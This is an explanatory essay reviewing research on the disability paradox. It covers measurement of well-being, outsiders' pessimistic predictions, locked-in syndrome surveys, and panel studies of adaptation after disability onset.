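# The disability paradox: how outsiders misjudge the quality of diminished lives, and whether AI would too

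## What the disability paradox is and how well-being is measured

The disability paradox is the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life while outsiders expect a poor one. An outsider here is anyone who judges a condition without living with it, including doctors and close relatives. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named the finding in *The disability paradox*. In their semi-structured interviews (set topics, free answers) with 153 disabled people, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

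That figure is less positive than its reputation suggests, since nearly half the group did not call their lives good. Gregory's encyclopedia entry *Disability and Well-Being* (2019) quotes Albrecht and Devlieger's own comparison, that 80–85% of people without disabilities report being satisfied or very satisfied. One percentage concerns quality of life and the other satisfaction, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it is large enough to suggest a real difference. Because every interviewee was disabled, the study doesn't show what outsiders expect. Gregory cites a 1978 study that covers both perspectives. On a scale from 0 to 1, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.52, and the general public rated it at 0.32.

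Albrecht and Devlieger's explanation was that interviewees' ratings of their lives depended on whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and kept up harmonious relationships with the people and surroundings they lived among. "Spirit" covers religious belief and any sense of purpose beyond oneself. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) applied this scheme to 28 British stroke survivors in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* Eight of them rated their health good or excellent despite significant disability, and they talked about exercise goals, gratitude, and encouragement from families and physiotherapists. Seven others rated their health only fair or poor despite minimal disability, and they talked more about pain, tiredness and worry.

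The pattern is consistent with the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a cheerful temperament could produce both the high rating and the talk of balance. Nobody in the sample had both significant disability and poor self-rated health, so the people for whom the paradox fails are missing.

In *The illusion of paradox* (2000), Tom Koch, a writer on medical ethics, denied that there was a paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* summarises his argument as being that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could account for the good ratings. Koch set out his reasoning more fully in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (2005). He argued that the ratings are surprising only if we assume that a physical condition predicts how good a life is. It doesn't, because quality of life also depends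 on age, education, work, family, income, expectations, and whether the pavements have curb cuts.

Koch is right that the data contain no contradiction, and Gregory agrees that this is not a paradox in the philosopher's sense. But outsiders still think sick and disabled people are less happy than those people say they are. Koch himself gave an explanation for this when he wrote that people without first-hand knowledge of a condition "judge out of ignorance". Ubel (2005), a physician who had spent years measuring the happiness of sick and disabled people, took the other side of the dispute in *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates*. He replied that many of them report more happiness than healthy people believe possible, and that researchers still need to find out why.

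### What counts as a disability

Philosophers disagree about how to define disability but mostly agree on the central cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) lists paraplegia, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, major depression and schizophrenia, among others. It also requires that a definition not make disability harmful by stipulation, because that would settle in advance whether disability lowers well-being.

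In the 1970s, disability activists in the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation distinguished impairment from disability, and the distinction has shaped the debate since. Their statement, which Gregory quotes, defined "impairment" as a missing limb or a defective limb, organ or bodily mechanism, and "disability" as the disadvantage that society adds by taking little or no account of people with impairments. On this usage, a woman who cannot move her legs has an impairment, and the steps up to her office disable her. Gregory points out that these definitions don't answer the question about well-being, which becomes how much harm an impairment does and by what means.

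Most researchers who measure well-being use the everyday word "disability" for the condition itself, though some separate impairments from limits on activities and social participation. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) made this separation in a Swiss survey of 18,760 people to see how far people's circumstances account for the good ratings. Definitions vary a lot between studies. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023), a review of the empirical work, found that some researchers count only physical disabilities while others include mental disabilities or chronic illness, and that some require an official certificate while others take people's word for it. Averages for "disabled people" from two studies may therefore describe quite different populations.

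### What well-being is

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The main theories fall into three families, and an episode from Ubel's life shows how they differ. For six to nine months, a strain injury in both arms kept him from playing the piano, a passion of some thirty years. He read and listened to music instead, and by his account his life was as good as ever. Then his hands healed, he learned a Liszt sonata, and he was sure that this had improved his life.

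Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter in the end. If reading pleased Ubel as much as playing had, they would say the injury harmed him only through the pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, so for them the harm depends on how much he still wanted to play. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as achievement, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. They could say that losing the ability to play made his life worse even if he was content, unless some other achievement took its place. *Disability and the Goods of Life* (Campbell, Nyholm and Walter, 2021) takes this last approach. It examines happiness, relationships, knowledge and achievement for four kinds of disability, and aims to dissolve what it calls the "alleged paradox".

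The choice of well-being theory affects how much a self-report, meaning a person's own rating of their life, mood or health, can prove. A hedonist has good reason to trust people about their own experiences. On an objective-list theory, a disabled person could report contentment sincerely and accurately and still lack something of value. An outsider who claims this would also need to show which good is missing and that nothing else supplies it.

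### What researchers measure

Researchers cannot read well-being off directly, and the things they record in its place can come apart.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of how their life is going, usually given as a number from 0 to 10. The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for well-being surveys, classes it as a reflective "life evaluation" and reports that close to 90% of its members collected life satisfaction data by 2023. Because the answer is a judgment, it depends on what comes to mind and on what the person compares their life with. Ubel notes that people report higher overall well-being on sunny days than on cloudy ones.

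Momentary mood is how a person feels when asked. Researchers prompt people many times over several days and average the answers, or ask them to recall how they felt over a short period. The OECD recommends a period such as 24 hours, because short periods give the most accurate reports of feeling. Memory and people's theories about their own lives affect mood data less. But mood data don't capture some things people care about, such as whether their life has a point. The OECD treats this sense of meaning and competence as a separate component of well-being, called eudaimonia.

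Health-related quality of life is the easiest of these measures to misinterpret, because the phrase covers very different instruments. In *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neuron disease ALS, Pols and Limburg (2015) observe that some researchers ask for an overall grade of happiness while others use questionnaires about functioning. The EuroQol, a standard questionnaire, includes the statement "I have no problems in walking about". A paraplegic woman cannot truthfully tick that, however much she enjoys her life, so her score is low partly because of what the questionnaire asks. The score is a reasonable record of her health, but using it as evidence that disability lowers well-being is close to circular. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* states that losing the use of one's legs makes one less healthy, other things equal, but that whether it makes one worse off remains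 an open question.

A proxy rating is a relative's, carer's or clinician's assessment of someone's quality of life, given on that person's behalf. Researchers use proxies when illness makes it hard for a person to answer. The proxy may know the person well but is still an outsider to the condition, so the rating may contain the error that researchers want to study.

The layout of a scale can change all these numbers. *Visual analogue scales* compared how people with dementia rated themselves with how proxies rated them on three versions of a scale. On one version, the patients' ratings averaged 73.3 and the proxies' 67.2, a difference of about 6 points. On another, the averages were 59.9 and 39.4, a difference of more than 20. Fewer patients completed the second of these versions (125 against 151), which may account for some of the change, but the size of the gap clearly depends partly on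 the scale.

### Where the gap could come from

If disabled people rate their lives much higher than outsiders guess, the outsiders may be predicting badly, the disabled people may be misreporting, or the two groups may be answering different questions. All three could be true at once, so the question is how much each contributes to the gap.

Outsiders may mispredict life with a disability because they focus too much on the disability itself. Sighted people asked about blindness think about not seeing, and not about the conversations, meals and arguments that would go on much as before. Psychologists call this a focusing illusion, in which people overrate the importance of whatever they have been asked to think about. Outsiders may also overlook hedonic adaptation, the fading of an emotional reaction to a lasting change. Many also know little about how disabled people get things done.

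Many people, including doctors, also doubt what disabled people say about their own well-being. When Ubel presented his results to colleagues, a leader of his institution congratulated him on showing how deeply these patients were in denial. There are also more careful reasons for doubt. Disabled people might overstate their well-being because they expect others to discount what they say, or because they want to ward off pity. They might also have changed what they mean by a given rating, which is called a response shift. Some philosophers suspect that disabled people have adaptive preferences, meaning that their wants have shrunk to fit a smaller set of options.

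Ubel grants that self-reports have flaws. In his group's research, people with Parkinson's disease reported different levels of well-being depending on whether the researchers approached them as patients or as members of the public. But a flaw can explain the gap only if it is large and pushes ratings upward. His group also found that dialysis patients overestimated how often they had very good moods and how often they had very bad ones, which does not obviously make their lives look better than they are. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* interprets the research as showing that changes in how people use the scale cannot be the main explanation.

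It is also possible that disabled people and outsiders are both right, because they are answering different questions. A sighted person asked "How good would your life be if you lost your sight?" may think about the loss itself, including the bad first months and the plans given up. A woman who has been blind for twenty years, asked "How good is your life?", answers about an ordinary week. Her 7 and the sighted person's 3 could both be fair answers.

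The groups may also interpret the scale differently. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affected how they distinguished milder conditions from more severe ones. In *Assessment of quality of life in cancer patients using anchoring vignettes*, patients and members of the public rated the health of the same two people described in vignettes. For the person with mainly physical problems, two groups of cancer patients gave average scores of 49.4 and 51.4, and the public gave 42.4. Patients scored the other person lower than the public did, so a general tendency to give higher scores can't explain the difference, at least for health ratings.

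To tell which of these is at work, researchers need more than one number from each group. They can, for example, check people's forecasts against what the same people later report, or sample mood as it happens.

### The gap claim and the no-loss claim

Two claims get confused with each other in this literature. The gap claim is that outsiders underrate the quality of disabled people's lives. The no-loss claim is that disability does not reduce well-being on average. The evidence for the gap claim is good, but most comparative studies contradict the no-loss claim.

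An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose disabled people rate their lives at 6.5 out of 10 on average, other people rate theirs at 7.5, and outsiders guess that disabled people would answer 3. If we take the ratings at face value, the outsiders' guess is 3.5 points too low. They imagine a gap of 4.5 points when the real one is 1, and they place fairly good lives below the midpoint of the scale. Correcting their guess would still leave the one-point gap.

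People confuse the two claims in both directions. Some hear that disabled people have lower well-being on average and conclude that the grim guesses were right. Others do the reverse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disability scholars often cite studies of the gap as though they showed equal well-being. For example, the legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger wrote in 2007 that people who become disabled typically have little or no lasting loss of enjoyment of life, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes quoted them with approval. Hiller checked the sources and found that they mostly show disabled people living decent or good lives, which describes their level of well-being but leaves the comparison open.

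Even when the average difference is well established, we may not know what causes it or how it is spread across people. The missing point in the example could come from pain, poverty, or ableism, meaning prejudice and social arrangements that disadvantage disabled people. The loss could also be very uneven. If nine disabled people in ten lost nothing and the tenth lost ten points, the average loss would still be one point, and a guess based on that average would be wrong about all ten.

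## Surveys of disabled people and of the people who judge their lives

Most of the commonly quoted figures for the gap come from surveys that questioned people only once. Some asked outsiders what they expected life with a disability to be like, and others asked disabled people how they were doing. Very few did both, so the usual comparison is between outsiders' guesses and disabled people's answers to a slightly different question.

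### What doctors and emergency staff expect

The best evidence on doctors' views is a national American survey. For *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) posted a questionnaire and $50 in cash to 1,400 randomly chosen physicians in seven specialties. Of those eligible, 714 completed it, a response rate of 61%. One question was how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without disability. On a scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", 82.4% of the doctors chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

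Iezzoni and colleagues think this suggests that many doctors may hold biased views. They doubt that four-fifths of doctors would say the same about patients from racial minorities. They are probably right, but this shows how freely doctors voice the view, not that it is false. The 82.4% combines the two "worse" answers, so in the previous section's invented example, it would include both someone who guessed 6.5 for disabled people's lives and someone who guessed 3. Disabled people do report lower well-being on average, so a doctor who ticked "a little worse" gave the answer that most comparative research supports.

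The sample also left out rehabilitation specialists and doctors at military and veterans' hospitals, many of whom see a lot of disabled patients. But 36.2% of the respondents said that they or a family member had a significant disability, so some of these supposed outsiders were disabled themselves or had seen disability at home. Two other answers are harder to defend as accurate beliefs about well-being. Only 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcome disabled patients into their practices, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give them equally good care.

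An older survey comes much closer to showing an error. For *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Of the 153 who replied, only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of 128 people with high-level injuries had said they were. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, but 86% of the injured group reported one. The staff treat such injuries in the first hours, and 41% of them thought resuscitation after a severe injury was too aggressive. If they were injured themselves, 22% would want nothing done to ensure their survival and another 23% would want only pain relief.

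People often repeat these figures loosely. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, describes the staff as the patients' own emergency doctors, nurses and technicians, but the patients' ratings came from a separate, earlier survey. *Surrogate Wars*, an article on end-of-life disputes, attributes the 18% and the 92% to Iezzoni's survey of physicians. The reported size of the comparison group also varies. Gerhart and Corbet (1995), in *Uninformed Consent*, give the same 92% for 216 survivors.

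Gerhart and Corbet also published answers to questions about self-esteem, which are more informative than the main figures. The emergency staff answered once as themselves and once as if they had quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs).

| Share who agreed that they | Staff, as themselves | Survivors | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| have worth as a person | 98% | 95% | 55% |
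| have a positive outlook | 96% | 91% | 57% |
| are generally satisfied with themselves | 95% | 72% | 57% |
| sometimes feel useless | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| sometimes think they are no good | 26% | 39% | 83% |

Gerhart and Corbet describe the survivors and the staff as very similar, which is true of some rows and not of others. On personal worth, the staff imagined a fall of 43 points and the survivors were only 3 points lower, so nearly all of the imagined loss was a mistake. On satisfaction with oneself, the staff imagined a fall of 38 points and the survivors were 23 points lower. Outsiders exaggerated there too, but more than half of the drop they imagined was present in the survivors' answers. (The injury need not have caused all of it, since survivors and hospital staff differ in other ways.)

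The 92% may be too high, because people who died early or refused treatment could not be asked whether they were glad to be alive. But including them would lower the figure to 18% only if there were about four of them for every person who answered, and none were glad to be alive. A more serious worry is that the staff, who see patients on the worst day of their lives, may have pictured only the first weeks of such a life.

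One survey avoids part of this problem by having outsiders predict how disabled people would answer. *Psychosocial adjustment of post-poliomyelitis ventilator assisted individuals* (1992) covered ventilator-dependent polio survivors and 273 health professionals without physical disabilities. Of the 380 ventilator users who answered the question, 14.7% were dissatisfied with their lives, compared with 8.5% of the professionals and 7% of the general population in an earlier study. When the professionals predicted the answers of severely disabled ventilator users, they underestimated the users' satisfaction and overestimated the hardship of using a ventilator. This single study supports the gap claim and counts against the no-loss claim.

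Some of the outsiders' pessimism may have little to do with disability. In *Most People Are Happy*, Diener and Diener (1996) asked working adults, psychology students and trainee clinical psychologists what share of Americans say they are satisfied with life. The average guess in each group fell between 48% and 61%, but the actual figure was 82–84%. The same people guessed that 24–34% of psychiatric patients living outside hospital feel more good emotion than bad, but the actual figure was 57%. They underestimated the well-being of psychiatric patients about as much as that of Americans in general.

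They weren't all gloomy about disability, either. Between 24% and 43% of each group thought that people with severe, multiple disabilities were mostly unhappy, while nearly everyone thought the same of unemployed men. With only 88 respondents, the study is too small to settle much. It also can't explain the answers of Gerhart's emergency staff, who were predicting their own feelings. But if outsiders are asked only about disabled people, their answers can't show whether they have a low opinion of disabled lives in particular or of other people's lives in general.

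### What disabled people report

Mehnert and colleagues (1990) surveyed adults with conditions including physical disabilities, serious illnesses, sensory disabilities and mental health conditions. Diener and Diener report that 68% said they were somewhat or very satisfied with their lives, and that more than half were satisfied even in the lowest income group. Hiller reports that the share who were satisfied fell with severity, from 86% of people with slight disabilities to 80% for moderate, 61% for somewhat severe and 49% for very severe disabilities. Disabled people were also more than four times as likely as other people to say they were dissatisfied.

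The overall figure of 68% is good evidence that a typical disabled life is not miserable. But satisfaction declined steeply with severity, and about half of the people at the severe end did not call themselves satisfied. An outsider who assumes that severity makes no difference would overestimate how satisfied they are. Hiller reports a similar pattern from Uppal's 2006 study, in which happiness fell as severity rose but did not depend on the type of physical disability.

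Results for single conditions don't always fit this pattern. Gerhart and Corbet cite a large study of people with spinal cord injuries in which life satisfaction was unrelated to severity and rose after the first year. This may be because studies define severity differently. A neurologist can grade a spinal injury by its position, but when people grade their own disability, those who are coping badly may well call the same condition more severe. Dijkers did find, in a 1997 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), that average life satisfaction is lower among people with spinal cord injuries than in the general population. Hiller quotes him as finding the consistency of this result "quite convincing".

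Averages like these cover very different lives. In *The quality of life experienced by persons with spinal cord injury*, a Finnish study, one respondent gave their motto as "I make my life a full ten". Another, who had lost sensation in the lower body at 26, wrote that anyone could imagine how that would feel. Some respondents also described being refused health services or benefits, and feeling that nobody had listened to them about their symptoms.

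People who have been disabled from birth tend to rate their lives higher than people who became disabled later. Hiller cites a 1992 study by Kinney and Coyle in which the difference was small but statistically reliable. Sighted people who imagine going blind are imagining a disability acquired later, so their guesses may be especially inaccurate for people who have never seen.

Fellinghauer and colleagues used the Swiss Health Survey to study self-rated health, on a scale from very good to very poor, rather than quality of life. They drew a network of 20 variables, with a line between two variables only if the two remained associated after allowing for the other 18. No line ran directly from impairment to self-rated health. Every route between them passed through people's circumstances, such as social support, marriage and paid work, and then through limits on everyday activities like shopping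 or dressing. They give the example of Tim, a wheelchair user whose wife gives him a lot of support. Because of her help, he may have no limits on what he does, and so no reason to call his health poor.

Fellinghauer and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that the disability paradox seems to dissolve once researchers consider people's circumstances. They designed the method to keep false links out of the network, which makes it likely to miss weak but real ones. Their list of impairments included tiredness, poor sleep and a very high or low body weight, so about 71% of the Swiss respondents had at least one. Results for people who sleep badly may not apply to people who cannot move their arms. The survey also had no data on assistive technology or health services, which would matter a great deal to someone like Tim. Because the researchers had only one set of answers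 from each person, they couldn't tell whether a lack of support turns impairments into limits or people with more limits lose their support.

For severe impairment, Fellinghauer and colleagues quote a more useful figure from an Australian national survey. In 2007–08, 40% of people with a severe or profound impairment rated their health as good, very good or excellent. That is a high share, since one would expect severely impaired people to rate their health low, but it is still a minority.

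### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome, the extreme case, usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves a person fully conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. Most people with it can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and they communicate by code. Some later recover a little speech or movement.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. They asked them to rate their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. The researchers chose these reference points to discourage people from comparing their lives with those of other patients. Sixty-five people gave usable answers. Forty-seven (72%) rated their lives at 0 or above, which the researchers counted as happy, and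 18 (28%) rated them below 0.

Counting a score of 0 as "happy" is generous, because 0 is the midpoint between the best and worst times of a person's life. But the median in the happy group was +3, so most of those people were not borderline cases. The median in the unhappy group was −4, close to the worst time of their lives. Because the two groups were so far apart, an average over the whole sample would describe few of the people in it.

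The same people's answers about death are harder to interpret. If their hearts stopped, 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them, and even in the happy group only half would. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the claim of happiness. The answers can be consistent, since a person may value the life they have and still not want to risk waking up with further brain damage. Some may also have meant that they were happy given their condition. Only 7% expressed a wish for euthanasia, but that is 4 of the 59 people who answered, and euthanasia was illegal in their country.

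Two details affect what the survey can prove. Just over half of the sample had recovered some speech and 70% had recovered some movement, so many were no longer in the state that outsiders picture. Also, 82% felt comfortable in their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. A hedonist could disregard this lack of important activity if the person was content, but on an objective-list theory that counts achievement, it might be a serious loss even for someone who scored +3.

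Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, used the same scale and recruited through the same patients' association to see whether ratings last. They sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back, 46 of them with a rating. The median was 1.5, and a quarter of the ratings were −3 or lower. Six years later 39 people replied again, but only 30 had given a rating both times. Of those 30, 11 had improved and 10 had stayed the same, which gives the study's figure of 70% "stable or improved". The 30 were about 15% of the people first contacted, so the study shows that good ratings can last for years in this condition but doesn't establish that they usually do.

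Rousseau and colleagues also found that people whose physical condition had worsened, for example with new chronic pain or the need for a feeding tube, did not give significantly lower ratings than the others. Their average was lower, though (0.8 against 1.6), and with only 11 people in this group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The two French studies found very different answers about resuscitation. In 2007, 67% of Rousseau's respondents wanted it. Bruno and colleagues wrote to members of the same association in January 2008, and 42% of their respondents wanted it. Such answers may depend heavily on who replies or how researchers word the question. They also change with time. Of 23 people in Rousseau's study who wanted resuscitation in 2007, 15 still wanted it in 2013. In the same period, one person who had wished for euthanasia stopped wishing for it.

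The motor neuron disease ALS can also lead to a locked-in state, usually over years. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 people in this state at home in Poland, for three to four hours each. On the French scale, 11 rated their lives above 0 and 8 below. But 17 of the 19 scored above the midpoint on a second questionnaire, which let each person choose the five areas of life that mattered most to them. About a quarter had clinically relevant depression.

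All 19 said they would choose their current life support again, including 12 who had not chosen it the first time because doctors put them on invasive ventilation in an emergency. Two had a clinically relevant wish for a hastened death. The family members who looked after them were asked to guess the patients' answers, and they overestimated the patients' depression. They also guessed a lower quality of life than the patients reported. In so small a sample, that difference could be due to chance, a caveat missing from the abstract's claim that carers underestimated well-being.

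*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found mostly "reasonable" well-being, meaning scores similar to or better than a reference standard. It also found that between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia. Such thoughts do not necessarily mean a settled wish to die. Bruno and colleagues cite a study in which four of seven long-term patients had had suicidal thoughts, but all seven wanted life-sustaining treatment. The studies in this literature are small. The largest locked-in sample for which the review gives a size had 67 people, and the three largest all came from France, so some people may appear in more than one of them.

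### Missing people, helpers and comparison groups

In the French study, Bruno and colleagues wrote to 168 people, of whom 47 rated their lives at 0 or above and 103 gave no usable answer. The true share of happy people in the association could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers think most of the biases pushed the ratings upwards. The people who replied but skipped the well-being questions were in more pain and had less education than those who answered them.

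Many people die before they can be surveyed. Rousseau and colleagues cite a death rate of 87% in the first four months for locked-in syndrome caused by a stroke or other blood-vessel damage. In the French survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, but the same pattern would appear without any adaptation if unhappy patients died sooner or if doctors treated their complications less vigorously.

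Some people cannot answer a questionnaire by ordinary means. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, brain scans reveal awareness in roughly 15% of patients diagnosed as vegetative. One man, presumed vegetative for 12 years, answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining different activities. He was not in pain, and he enjoyed watching hockey on television. We can't assume that other patients would answer the same way, but his answers show how little outsiders can tell about such a life from the bedside. In a survey that the paper cites, 82% of health professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state.

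Helpers may also have biased the answers. Relatives assisted the French respondents, with written advice not to influence them, but a man who relies on his wife to feed him, wash him and spell out his words may not want her to write down −4. The Polish researchers let many of their patients answer through an eye-tracking device, and 58% rated their lives above 0, compared with the 72% at 0 or above in Bruno's survey. Helpers could have inflated the French ratings, but the disease, the country and the cut-off also differed. Rousseau found that people who used a yes-or-no code, and so probably relied most on helpers, gave lower ratings than the rest. Unless the frustration of such limited communication hides the effect, helpers do not seem to raise ratings much.

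Survey results also depend on whom disabled people are compared with. Hospital staff have jobs and are mostly healthy, so they set a high standard. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a 2025 study of patients on ventilators after spinal cord injury, argues that comparisons with healthy people mix up the effects of the injury with those of serious illness. It compared these patients with others in intensive care instead. It also cites an earlier study in which only 25.1% of people with spinal cord injuries thought the injury was likely to be permanent and 86.9% hoped for a full recovery. Those who were hopeful were more satisfied with their lives. Some good ratings may therefore depend on an expectation of recovery that will turn out to be false, and a single survey cannot show what happens to those ratings afterwards.

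General surveys can also make disability look worse than it is in the long run. Hiller notes that the general studies with only cross-sectional results, which compare different people at a single point in time, all find lower well-being among disabled people. But a random sample includes some people who became disabled very recently and whose well-being is still at its lowest, and they lower the average. Cross-sectional results also don't show how satisfied people were before they became disabled. If they were already poorer or less happy than others, part of the difference would exist even without disability. To separate these possibilities, researchers need ratings from the same people before and after they became disabled.

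## Studies that follow people before and after they become disabled

The study that people most often cite as evidence that happiness fully recovers after disability found that it had not. In the popular version of *Lottery winners and accident victims*, which Philip Brickman and two colleagues published in 1978, people with spinal cord injuries return to their old level of happiness within two years. Hiller went back to the numbers and found that the 29 accident victims rated their past happiness at 4.41 out of 5 and their present happiness, about a year after the injury, at 2.96. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, add that the victims were also less satisfied than a comparison group, by a statistically significant margin.

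Brickman's team was surprised that the drop wasn't larger. A rating of 2.96 is still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. So the study supports the claim that outsiders overestimate how much happiness disabled people lose and counts against the claim that they lose none, though 29 people are too few to settle either.

The 4.41 is the weak number because nobody had asked these people how happy they were before their accidents, and someone who has just lost the use of their legs may well remember the past as better than it was. Panel surveys avoid this problem. Researchers interview the same people every year, whatever happens to them, so those who become disabled have already rated their lives. Most earlier research on adaptation had no such ratings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*.

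A panel also avoids comparing disabled people with others who may have been happier all along. Oswald and Powdthavee charted 61 people in a British panel who became unable to work through sickness or disability. On a scale from 1 to 7, their life satisfaction averaged about 4.8 in each of the two years before onset, 3.7 in the year of onset, and 4.1 two years later. People without disabilities averaged 5.28. Compared with other people, the group was 1.2 points down after two years, but compared with its own past it was only 0.7 down. The rest of the difference was there before anyone reported a disability. (Some of it may still be an effect of disability, because some of these people were probably getting ill already.)

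### What the German and British panels found

The psychologist Richard Lucas published the first large panel study of disability in 2007. He followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a shorter time. Germany certifies disability as a percentage, and Hiller reports that people with a mild disability, around 25%, lost very little life satisfaction, while those with moderate to severe disabilities lost a lot and had not regained it five years later. After Lucas adjusted for changes in work and income, disabled people were still 0.50 standard deviations below their own starting level, and he saw no sign of adaptation.

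A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If life satisfaction followed a bell curve, a fall of half a standard deviation would take someone from the middle to about the 31st percentile. People certified as 100% disabled fell much further, by 1.20 standard deviations, according to *Bumps on the Treadmill*, a blog post that quotes a review Lucas co-wrote. On the same assumption, that fall would take someone from the middle to about the 12th percentile.

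The economists Oswald and Powdthavee used the same panels and reached a different conclusion. In their main analysis, of the British data, they counted as disabled anyone who described themselves as long-term sick or disabled when asked about their work situation. They called the disability moderate if the person could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes, and severe if the person was unable to do at least one of these.

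They estimated the effect of disability with two statistical models. A fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves in other years. A random-effects model also uses differences between people, which can hide a recovery. If people who stay disabled for a long time were less satisfied to begin with, their low ratings may appear in a random-effects model as an effect of the long disability. The table shows how many points of life satisfaction a person loses when newly disabled and when they have also been disabled for the previous three years.

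| Model | Disability | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years too | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | Moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects | Severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |
| Fixed effects | Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About 50% |
| Fixed effects | Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | About 30% |
| Fixed effects, people who answered every year | Severe | 0.64 | 0.23 | Over 60% |

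The fixed-effects rows are better evidence about adaptation. But the share regained after severe disability doubles when the sample includes only people who answered every year. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and Oswald and Powdthavee call their calculations illustrative.

They also considered whether the recovery could be an illusion. If unhappy disabled people dropped out of the survey, the average would rise without anyone feeling better, but becoming disabled did not make people significantly more likely to drop out the following year. A response shift, in which people change how they use the rating scale, is harder to exclude. A disabled person might think, in the researchers' words, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". The researchers reply that people with long-standing disabilities still give lower ratings, which would be odd if they had completely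 changed how they use the scale. This is a fair argument against a complete change, but a partial one remains possible. The researchers saw a similar recovery in answers to a questionnaire on psychological distress.

*What Happens to People After Moderate and Serious Disability?*, Powdthavee's later study of the British panel, looked at satisfaction with separate parts of life, such as health, income and social life. Moderately disabled people recovered completely in these areas. Severely disabled people showed little recovery in any area that the disability had affected, and their largest losses were in health, then income, then social life. The result for severe disability is much closer to Lucas's than to the optimistic last row of the table.

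Pagán-Rodríguez was the only researcher in Hiller's review to find a full recovery. *Onset of disability and life satisfaction* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2011) used the same German panel as Lucas, but only men aged 21 to 58. Disability lowered their life satisfaction considerably, but it eventually returned to the level of men who had not become disabled. *Longitudinal Analysis of the Domains of Satisfaction Before and After Disability* (Pagán-Rodríguez, 2012) put the recovery at five years after onset. Satisfaction with leisure recovered in three years and satisfaction with income and housing in five, but satisfaction with health never fully recovered.

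### Why the same data gave different answers

Oswald and Powdthavee suspected, but weren't certain, that their results differed from Lucas's because his statistical method resembles a random-effects model. Later work suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. Poole (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Disability Onset on Individual and Family Wellbeing*, applied a fixed-effects model to a newer British panel covering 2009 to 2018. People whose disability was both long-term and severe lost between 0.7 and 1.3 points on a 7-point scale and had not returned to their starting level seven years later.

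*Adaptation To Disability* (Ta, 2019) also used fixed effects on the same survey and years, and found that people regained between 20% and 80% of the loss after three years or more. The data and type of model are so similar that the results probably differ because the two researchers studied different groups of people. Poole found lasting losses among people with substantial difficulties in several areas of life. Ta defined disability more broadly and limited the main sample to people whose life satisfaction had fallen in the year they became disabled.

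That restriction probably exaggerates adaptation. People's ratings rise and fall from year to year for many reasons. If a researcher keeps only people whose rating fell in one particular year, some of them will just have been having a bad week, and their next rating will tend to be higher whether or not they have adapted.

Who is in these samples depends heavily on how disability is defined. In the newer British panel, Ta counted 124,417 yearly interviews in which someone reported a long-standing impairment, illness or disability. Only 12,789 counted as disabled by the work-situation question that Oswald and Powdthavee used. That question misses disabled people who have jobs or have retired, while the broader one includes many people with fairly mild conditions, who have less to adapt to. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* (2023) looked at the start of any chronic disease and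 found that life satisfaction fell only about half as far as satisfaction with health, then rose slightly.

Pagán-Rodríguez's definition of disability is the main reason Hiller discounts his results. In the 2012 study, 63% of the men counted as disabled because they had reported poor health two years in a row. The men also stayed in the sample if their disability ended after the first year, whereas Lucas included only people who were still disabled three years after onset. Some of the men whose satisfaction recovered may simply have got well.

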